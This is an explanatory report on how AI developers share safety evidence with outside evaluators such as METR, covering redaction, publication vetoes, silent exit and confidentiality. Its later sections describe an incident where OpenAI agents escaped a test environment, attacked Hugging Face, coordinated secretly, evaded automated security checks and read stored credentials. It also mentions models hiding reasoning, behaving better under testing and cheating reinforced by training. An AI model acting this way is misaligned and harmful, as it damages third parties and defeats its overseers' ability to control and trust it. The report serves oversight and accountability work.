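# Disclosing AI safety evidence through intermediaries while keeping control

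## What an intermediary channel is and what the discloser keeps

An intermediary channel is a way to check evidence about an AI system's safety without publishing it. The company or state that holds the evidence shows it to a third party, which examines it and passes on a limited result, such as a written opinion or a test score. Nonprofit evaluators and government institutes already do this for some of the largest AI companies, and researchers have proposed technical versions in which a sealed computing environment does the checking. The company or state keeps much of its control, meaning its authority over the evidence and the decisions that follow from it.

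*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had its bioweapon classifiers off for contractors' conversations over 11 months. These classifiers are filters meant to catch dangerous requests about biology. Many outsiders would want to check this finding. The figures came from Anthropic's own risk report, in which the company also downgraded its February verdict.

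Anthropic published that much itself. A regulator would probably want more: the logs, the answers the models gave with the filters off, and tests of how far those answers could help someone build a weapon. If the company published all of that, rivals could learn how it trains and guards its models, and attackers could learn which requests work. A plaintiff would also gain a dated document, in the company's own words, recording that a safeguard was missing, unless legal privilege covered it. These reasons for secrecy can be sincere or can serve as excuses, and an outsider who can't see the records can't tell which.

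In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public transparency can't solve this problem alone, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. They point out that companies routinely show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers on controlled terms. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also reviews AI companies' own risk reports. Its June 2025 note, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?*, gives its views on which information helps reveal the risks of the most advanced models.

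### The three roles

The *discloser* is the company or state that holds the evidence and decides to share some of it. The *intermediary* is the person, body or technical system that receives or checks the evidence. The *recipient* is whoever the result is for, whether a regulator, a foreign state, an international body or the public.

One piece of evidence from 2025 passed through all three. Anthropic had drafted a report in which it argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It based this partly on the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. That claim depends on the model's *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions,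 the model may learn to stop writing them down, in which case their absence from the chain of thought proves little.

While reviewing the draft, METR asked Anthropic how much training pressure of this kind there had been. Anthropic first answered that it was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised sections of its report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) disclosed that the pressure had existed to a limited extent.

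The public got a short statement and a more accurate report, but not Anthropic's written answers, which METR was unable to publish. The episode shows the value of an intermediary, since the correction came only after METR pressed the point. But METR also depended on Anthropic to go back and look.

Chains of thought are one kind of safety evidence. Capability tests, which measure what a model can do, are another. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long autonomous work, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking, among other things. Companies also hold records of misbehaviour, such as transcripts in which a model cheated or ignored instructions, and records of what automated monitors flagged and how often they were right. They also write safety arguments that tie the other evidence together. In its 2025 report, for example, Anthropic set out nine routes by which a model could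 commit sabotage and argued that each contributed little risk.

Evidence from models, transcripts and staff interviews is hard to judge separately. The Decoder reported METR's view that a thorough investigation of misbehaviour would need all three, including complete transcripts and the models themselves to reproduce the behaviour.

### Six retained powers

A discloser that opens its records to an intermediary can still keep a say over six things: scope, access, attribution, publication, withdrawal and consequences.

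*Scope* is the choice of questions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, took on only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. A favourable opinion on that chapter would give a reader no information about the others. AI developers regard such choices as theirs to make. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results.

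*Access* is what the intermediary may see and use once the question is settled. It can be broad and still have strict limits. Reuters reported that Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits.

*Attribution* is the power to decide whether a fact carries the discloser's name. Companies in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could have METR anonymise non-public information about them. They also had a strong form of *withdrawal*. Until a company approved some of its non-public information for the report, it could leave without the public hearing of it.

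Most of the open disputes have been over *publication*. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and stated at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post (METR, 2026). Anthropic held a similar right over METR's 2025 review under a nondisclosure agreement, but changed nothing. METR had an informal understanding that the purpose was to prevent leaks of confidential information, and that Anthropic would not be approving conclusions about risk. That is reassuring about that one review, but an informal understanding is a weak safeguard if the findings are ever seriously damaging.

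Redaction is a narrower form of the same power. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with the later model Claude Opus 4.6, covers five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little harm. It accepted the redactions overall because it judged that disclosure would have done Anthropic some harm while adding little to the public's understanding of the risk.

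Disclosure is hardest when the secret information is also safety evidence. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In the 2025 review, for example, Anthropic had redacted its estimate of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. (Effective compute is the amount of computation that would produce the same performance if algorithms had not improved.) A competitor would like to know that number, but it was also part of the case that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR thought the redaction appropriate but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted information, and the final report included a statement that METR had received such an estimate.

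Last, the discloser keeps control over the *consequences* of a review. METR ended its 2025 review with recommendations on incident tracking, further tests and the filtering of training data, and it was up to Anthropic to decide what to do about them. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's internal safety processes and governance. The timing of a review can also leave the release decision to the company. METR's March 2026 review could hardly have been a condition of releasing Opus 4.6, because the model had been in public use for weeks by the time METR finished. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that uneventful record.

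Companies can give up one of these powers and keep most of its value through another. In the 2026 pilot, participants had no right to approve METR's public report as a whole, but each could remove its own non-public facts from it.

### What "verified" can mean

An intermediary that vouches for evidence may be vouching that the evidence is authentic, that it is complete, or that it concerns the system people actually use.

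Authenticity means that the records are genuine and the answers true. In 2025, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the company's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. This design is sensible because a company that wanted to mislead would have to rely on people who didn't know what answers it had given. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, which is a limited check. METR also stated that it could not directly verify the effective compute estimates.

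Completeness is harder to check, since an outsider can't easily notice what is missing. In a checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it had held back nothing researchers would consider essential for judging dangerous autonomous capabilities. Anthropic also marked each redaction in the text, and METR, which had both versions, attested to this, so readers could see where material had been removed. Marked redactions don't reveal facts that never entered the report. During the 2026 review, Anthropic told METR privately that a scan of its training environments, meant to detect incentives toward power-seeking, had failed to run on 4% of them. It also disclosed that experiments on the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems. METR included both facts in its review but did not examine whether each thing it had learned privately belonged in Anthropic's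 report.

A company that didn't look very hard for worrying incidents may truthfully state that it found none. METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, and that it share them with reviewers.

An intermediary's evidence may not apply to the system in use if the intermediary tested a different version of the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint (the version saved at the end of development) and a "railfree" variant. Outside testers have often worked on earlier checkpoints, a practice that OpenAI dates back to GPT-4. Early access leaves time to fix problems, but the model that ships may behave differently. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that replicating a company's tests may require a near-identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which is often difficult to achieve. Even if the versions match at the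 time of testing, Brundage and colleagues warn that later changes to the model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

The same authors propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit depends on trusting the company. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible. By that assessment, a "verified" claim from this period usually meant that a competent outsider had found the company's account consistent with what they were allowed to see.

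An intermediary is useful partly because it can also test the discloser's reasoning. Authentic and complete evidence about the right model can still fail to support the conclusion drawn from it. METR's 2025 review raised three significant issues and nine minor ones. One of its doubts was whether Opus 4 might recognise that it was being tested and behave better as a result, which would undercut Anthropic's assessment of the model's goals even if the company had reported the results honestly. METR still agreed that the risk was low, in part because the model's abilities were limited.

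### Degrees of deniability

Disclosers also differ in how much they are willing to admit by taking part. A *deniable channel* lets the discloser avoid confirming that it took part, that the evidence is its own, or that it accepts the recipient's authority.

In the most secretive intermediary channels, outsiders do not know that the discloser is taking part. METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and calling its developer the playful-panda lab, even when both people in the conversation know which company it is. Staff also learn not to confirm that they lack access to a model, because enough denials would reveal by elimination which models they can access.

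A weaker version makes participation public but leaves individual items unattributed. METR named Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI as the participants in its 2026 pilot but let each of them have particular facts anonymised. A reader may then know that something happened at one of the four companies, but can't connect it to a particular system and so can't ask whether that system is still in use.

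In the third version, the exchange is fully public, but the discloser concedes no legal or political authority. Anthropic put its name to its sabotage reports and invited METR to comment publicly on the redactions, but this gave METR no power to order anything. Some experts told Reuters that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. "Deniable" is a slightly odd word for an arrangement this open, since the discloser denies only that anyone was entitled to the evidence. For a state dealing with a rival, denying that entitlement may matter more than the evidence itself.

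Leaks and whistleblowing differ from disclosure through an intermediary because the discloser does not authorise them. Companies worry that an intermediary could become a source of leaks, and Reuters reported that they had discussed having their own employees observe outside evaluators at work. Intermediaries can have concerns about companies too. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle over the sabotage report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy concerning sabotage. That answer would not have covered an employee who had gone straight to a journalist.

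## METR's 2026 pilot, in which four companies reported through one evaluator

In early 2026, four rival AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let an outside evaluator, METR, assess the risks from the AI systems they used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report covering all four. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026), which advised METR on the agreements, calls the public report the first independent, cross-industry assessment of the risk of losing control of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision).

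METR's earliest work with AI companies had given it no right to publish its findings at all.

### From private tests to public reviews

METR began as the evaluation team of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed the team in 2022. The team left ARC and took its present name in December 2023.

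The team had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and did similar work on Anthropic's Claude. Some people took this for an audit, and METR publicly corrected them, describing the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. The work was under nondisclosure agreements, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its findings would affect release decisions.

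The testers' technical access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. OpenAI acknowledged that they could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) and never had the final version. That version could handle longer inputs and solved some problems better, and both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions in the tests. OpenAI wrote that testers would need to be able to fine-tune the final model before anyone could reliably judge its dangerous abilities.

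By the time of GPT-5 in 2025, METR could publish a report after OpenAI reviewed it. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what the public version left out, including details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato wrote that a company review was reasonable for a document that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight, and that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers had to take Sato's word about the effect of the redactions, but they knew what kinds of material were missing.

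### What a reviewer can add to a redacted report

In August 2025, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, along with its proposed redactions, and asked METR to comment publicly on them. METR published its review that October.

METR considered the nature and extent of the redactions and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. It also weighed the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency, and considered whether any redaction was material to METR's own disagreements with the report's claims.

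Of these, materiality is probably the most useful to an outsider. Anthropic had removed technical details about its training methods, its filtering of training data, the differences between successive models and the state of its internal research. METR found that, of the missing information, only the effective compute estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 mattered to its assessment. METR relied partly on this material when it agreed that the low-risk finding also applied to Opus 4.1. A careful reader can therefore tell where the public evidence is incomplete and they have to rely on METR's judgement.

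A reviewer can also get the report changed before anyone else reads it. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, about twice as many as the published version, and Anthropic had dealt with many of them by revising its report. When it published the report, Anthropic said it largely agreed with METR's review and with a parallel one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, but did not endorse every concern. It chose to publish promptly instead of waiting for everyone to agree.

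METR used the same four tests in March 2026 for the report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the redacted information had no large influence on its conclusions. But the public also couldn't see some of Anthropic's answers to the more than two dozen questions METR had asked.

METR marked several of its objections as resolved by private correspondence. For example, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse work on AI safety research, and METR wanted more analysis of why. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR dropped the objection, so readers know that the explanation satisfied METR but not what it was.

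Private evidence could also count against the company. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dramatically different goals from its predecessor, Opus 4.5, because the two models were similar. METR thought they differed too much for the older model's behaviour to offer strong assurance, partly because of what Anthropic had told it in confidence about changes in scale and training. METR reworded this passage because of publication review, so that it revealed less about those changes, but kept the objection.

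METR published two versions of the March review, one of the draft it first received and one of Anthropic's revised report. The revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the review of the original draft. This was a good choice, because readers could not have seen how much needed correcting from a review of the revised report alone.

### A critical review that the company could have blocked

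In May 2026, METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on whether its models could automate research and development, and found that the evidence did not support Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could. Five had at first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had gone back to them to clarify what they meant.

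Anthropic showed METR the questionnaire, which readers of the risk report did not have. METR pointed out in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at zero. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It listed this as a significant issue because Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one.

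METR's March review had repeated the claim that all five changed their answers. METR caught the error only in its next review, when it asked about the survey in more detail.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence.

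Anthropic held a general veto over the publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it. METR published the May review without redactions. This is some evidence that METR could publish bad news, although in this case it criticized the quality of an argument while agreeing with the conclusion. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout each review, that it was under way, so METR could disclose a review's existence before any veto.

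### How the pilot worked

In all of these reviews, the company wrote the risk assessment and METR responded to it, but METR wanted to write the assessment itself. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, set out a plan to assess several companies periodically and combine the results into a public report on the whole industry. METR said its work on GPT-5 had inspired the idea.

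Each assessment would cover the whole company rather than a single model. Companies can use powerful models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, so a review tied to a product launch comes too late for the risks of internal use. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called periodic assessments of companies much more promising for risks from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend.

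The pilot's assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including raw chains of thought. Raw access matters because a summary could leave out the passages an evaluator most needs to see. The companies also shared a wide range of non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. Some of this information concerned incidents of misbehaviour.

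METR combined this material with its own tests, public documents and evidence about models already on the market. It then prepared a private report for each company. After receiving their reports, the companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

One week before the planned publication date, METR sent the four companies a draft. It presented this as a courtesy and did not ask for their approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments, to correct facts or add information. On 19 May it published the report, which ran to more than 300 pages.

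METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially in the following months. The evidence was about nine weeks old by the time the public read the conclusion. METR tentatively planned to run a similar exercise in late 2026.

The powers were divided as follows.

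| Power | What each company could do | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Negotiate the terms before joining | Design the exercise and frame the public assessment |
| Access | Provide its internal models and non-public information | Test the models itself and add outside evidence |
| Attribution | Anonymise its own non-public facts | Name the companies that completed the pilot |
| Publication | Remove its own non-public facts and comment on a draft | Decide the final text without company approval |
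| Withdrawal | Leave silently until it approved any non-public facts for the report | Keep quiet about who had left |
| Consequences | Decide what to change in response | Publish its conclusions about risk |

METR thanked the companies for allowing more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier evaluations. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit certain reports for review and approval. The main gain was that the pilot agreements gave the companies no such right over the public report.

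### Silent exit

In exchange for this gain, METR allowed *silent exit*, meaning a company could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it approved including some of its non-public facts in the report.

The right to withdraw unannounced was more valuable because METR prepared the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures. A company could have read METR's assessment of it and then left. In the March and May reviews of Anthropic's reports, Anthropic could block publication but allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. In the pilot, no company could block the report, but any of them could have dropped out without the public knowing. The public can therefore tell that the four named companies stayed, but not whether any others left.

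A reasonable argument for offering such a right the first time is that a company that has never let an evaluator look at its internal use of AI can't predict what the evaluator will find, and may refuse to start if it can't withdraw. METR cites silent exit as an example of how its need for good relations with companies shaped the pilot's design. The drawback is that an assessment with this rule could cover only the companies that liked their results.

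### The redaction statement

METR put a *redaction statement* at the top of its report, which is an intermediary's public statement on whether the withheld material mattered to its conclusions. METR stated that, apart from cases it noted explicitly, none of the four companies had redacted information important to METR's conclusions.

The statement doesn't cover every redaction. METR noted a redaction in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note or any qualification of the statement, so the public saw a somewhat weaker case for those claims than METR had. A fact could also be important to customers or regulators for some other reason, and METR would have had no reason to note its removal.

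A later METR assessment shows what happens when the answer is less comfortable. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data and interviews with staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models' capabilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. This time METR told readers that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk had not survived redaction, as thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.)

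METR said it had observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so an outside expert who doubted the conclusion could not examine the reasoning behind it. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the speed-up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

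Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote, accepting that this made METR's work harder for others to check. McCandlish said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

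The safety reason is serious, but the redactions also benefit the company by protecting its lead. Readers can't tell from METR's statement which reason mattered more. They do learn that the main support for the conclusion is partly redacted, which they couldn't learn from the redacted text alone. Reuters reported that in October 2026, the month before this assessment came out, METR had proposed that developers disclose redactions and limits on access, and allow timely publication and private interviews with staff.

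### What METR left out to keep the companies on board

METR wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Besides silent exit and the redaction rules, it described several ways its need for good relations with companies had affected the work.

METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim about a company, which it said it did when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. METR lists these omissions among the effects of depending on companies, though an evaluator with no relationships to protect might well have dropped many of the same claims, since a weak and marginal accusation doesn't improve a report. Outsiders can't know how many claims METR left out or how close those decisions were.

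METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This removed much of what a regulator or a large customer would want from a report on four competitors. If one company had much weaker safeguards than the rest, an aggregate assessment of the industry would be unlikely to show it. But a ranking would have given any company that expected to come last a strong reason not to take part, and silent exit made it easy to leave.

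A reader commenting under METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The argument has some merit, though the dependence is not mainly financial. Donations fund METR, and Scripps News reported that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations. In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Companies do give it free access to models and tokens, the units in which they meter use, and its policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest that it can't mitigate. But METR can't use donations to replace access to unreleased models and internal records, which it would lose if a company stopped cooperating.

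METR still stands by its claims and conclusions. It called the pilot an excellent step towards a model of third-party assessment that others could repeat. It also said that future assessments, by METR or anyone else, should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

This defence is fairly persuasive for the main conclusion. No company could edit that conclusion, METR had tested the models itself, and the finding was unflattering to the four companies. METR also volunteered most of the possible criticisms of its own process. The defence is weaker for more detailed findings, such as which company had which problem, because the redactions, the anonymity and METR's own restraint all affected those details.

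### Keeping four rivals' secrets

An evaluator that works with four competitors has to keep each one's secrets from the other three and from the public. On 17 February 2026, the day after the assessment window opened, METR published an outline of how it does this.

METR sorts sensitive information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. The system covers METR's relationships with companies, policy work, funding and access to unreleased models. Staff put the level at the front of document titles and channel names so that they don't have to remember how sensitive the information is.

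When METR evaluates an unreleased model, only the researchers working on the evaluation may know which company developed it or see its outputs. They refer to the model by its animal codename. For each evaluation, METR also makes a separate copy of its testing software that only those researchers can open.

METR employees must give the same non-answer whenever they are asked which models METR has access to, even when the answer is a harmless no. If they denied having access to some models, they could reveal by elimination which ones METR does have. METR has new staff practise giving the non-answer in mock questioning. It also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as meeting titles on displays outside conference rooms and bets on public prediction markets where they may have inside information.

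METR staff may comment on a company using only public information. METR also asks them to avoid blanket remarks, such as that no company has anything close to a certain ability, except in official communications. Competitors could learn a good deal from even a reassuring remark of this kind if it came from someone who had tested several unreleased models. Some of the people who know the most about these companies can therefore share that knowledge publicly only through official reports, after the companies have had a chance to remove their secrets.

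Holding so much confidential material also makes METR a target. In August 2026 it disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's internet-facing infrastructure. METR wrote in its *Updates* that it believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident. A more successful attack could have exposed several companies' secrets at once, and would probably have made all of them less willing to share.

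## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability, some of the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had reduced the usual safeguards for the tests and that no human had directed the agents' actions. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. OpenAI linked the breach to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

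OpenAI held most of the evidence about its own failure. In METR's pilot earlier that year, four companies had volunteered for a planned assessment, so none of them faced the results alone. This incident involved one company and had a victim, and a member of Congress soon asked for the logs. OpenAI let outsiders investigate but limited what they could examine.

### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, METR published a proposal for how such inquiries should work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

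METR had two sets of questions, one about what happened and one about why. The first covered which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. For the second, investigators would try to find out whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

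The second set needs much more access. METR wanted outsiders to have access to transcripts, interviews and the models, and to be able to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, it also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see what difference it makes. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months, and said a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

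METR and OpenAI agreed on a narrow inquiry the next day. OpenAI (2026) announced that the assessment would also inform its own technical report.

### Seven questions and six days

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Greenblatt worked as a contractor for METR. OpenAI dictated the terms, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried, but METR described them as an agreement and set them out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

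Six of the inquiry's seven questions were close to questions in METR's proposal, mostly from the set about what happened. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a reasonable question, although the answer could shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all of the records the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later, so in practice they studied one week. OpenAI gave a reason for each date. It said, for example, that a model first gained administrator access to a piece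 of OpenAI's internal software on 26 June, but checking that statement was also out of scope.

The investigators could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, and they had to ask OpenAI for any further data. They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either, because it had encrypted the model and shut it down after the incident. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI let METR use its models for the analysis for free, which METR valued at roughly $400,000.

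OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. Cotra told the Times that their view of the incident had changed in big ways over those six days, and that they had learned how the agents organised themselves only on the last day.

The repeat visits also let the investigators check how complete their evidence was, which outsiders usually can't do. They had started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI selected, and soon had about 285. To estimate what they were missing, they took a random sample of messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. For most of the messages about the attack, that transcript was not in their set. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

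On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found with a simple search, similar to one the investigators had proposed. The investigators took a fresh sample of 100 messages and traced 99 of them to agents in the enlarged set.

This check was clever because it let the investigators use one dataset to measure the gap in another. It worked only within the dates and records that OpenAI provided, and it depended on OpenAI's goodwill. On 3 August the investigators had asked for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the limitation. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the data would take substantial extra time to assemble. If OpenAI had not later changed its decision, the public report would have been based on a minority of the evidence.

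The three investigators could not read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the incident. Wijk told the Times that the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the reasoning of the agents it was studying, and Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation". METR wrote that it could not rule out that the model had lied in some of its analysis. An intermediary that has to examine a company's evidence with that company's own product isn't fully independent, even if nobody at the company interferes. The investigators said that a similar inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time without AI help. That is a reason to give investigators more time as well as better tools.

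### Two reports on one day

METR published the investigators' 91-page report on 26 August. OpenAI published its own 38-page report the same day.

The outside investigation was not a check on OpenAI's report, though readers could easily have taken it for one. Its findings had informed the report, but the investigators did not see the report before publication and had no remit to confirm its claims. OpenAI also wrote that external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, had helped to validate its key findings. Elsewhere in the report, it described CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers.

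The outside investigators' main contribution was to show the scale of the incident. They found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The incident was much larger than previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had named two models, but many agents can run on one model at once. OpenAI had already disclosed at a security conference on 5 August that the agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. The investigators added a detailed account of how the agents worked together and why they joined the attack. They also found that the agents tried to avoid automated security checks at both companies but seemed to put less effort into avoiding detection by people, as Metz and Stone reported for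 Bloomberg.

OpenAI's report had less detail about that week but covered May to late July, and some of the most damaging facts were in the part that outsiders did not examine. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about one of the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised against stopping the test because they saw no need to. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, after an outage and some security fixes, and the agents began breaking out again the next day. The company conceded that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

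After the attack on Hugging Face, the agents turned to OpenAI's own systems. Metz and Stone reported that the agents read nearly 1,000 stored passwords and access keys. This part of the incident peaked on 19 July, six days after the end of the period that the outside investigators covered. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told the Times that the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. Shlegeris thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure probably mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

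OpenAI also gave its own answer to METR's second set of questions, about causes. It reported that complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. This explanation is plausible and unflattering to OpenAI. It matters a good deal for whether the same thing will happen again, but no outsider had a mandate to test it.

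OpenAI itself published the missed warnings and the attack on its own systems, so it would be unfair to call the narrow scope a cover-up. People have some reason to believe a company when it admits a mistake, but they still can't tell whether it has admitted all of them. An inquiry into OpenAI's response might have told them.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to the investigation's narrow date range on the day of publication. When Representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI questions about the incident, the company cited the outside report among other documents. The Office of Representative Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) told OpenAI that the company might have limited an independent audit, and that new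 research suggested the operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. OpenAI could cite a credible outside report to Congress, but it also faced complaints about the limits on the inquiry.

### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI and METR agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. This gave OpenAI broad power over what could be published, because nearly all of the evidence came from inside the company. The guaranteed right to describe scope and terms was valuable because it let METR publish the limits on the investigation that critics later objected to.

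The investigators sent OpenAI several drafts between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI returned its last redactions and edits two days before publication. OpenAI also commented on matters other than secrecy, and in response METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

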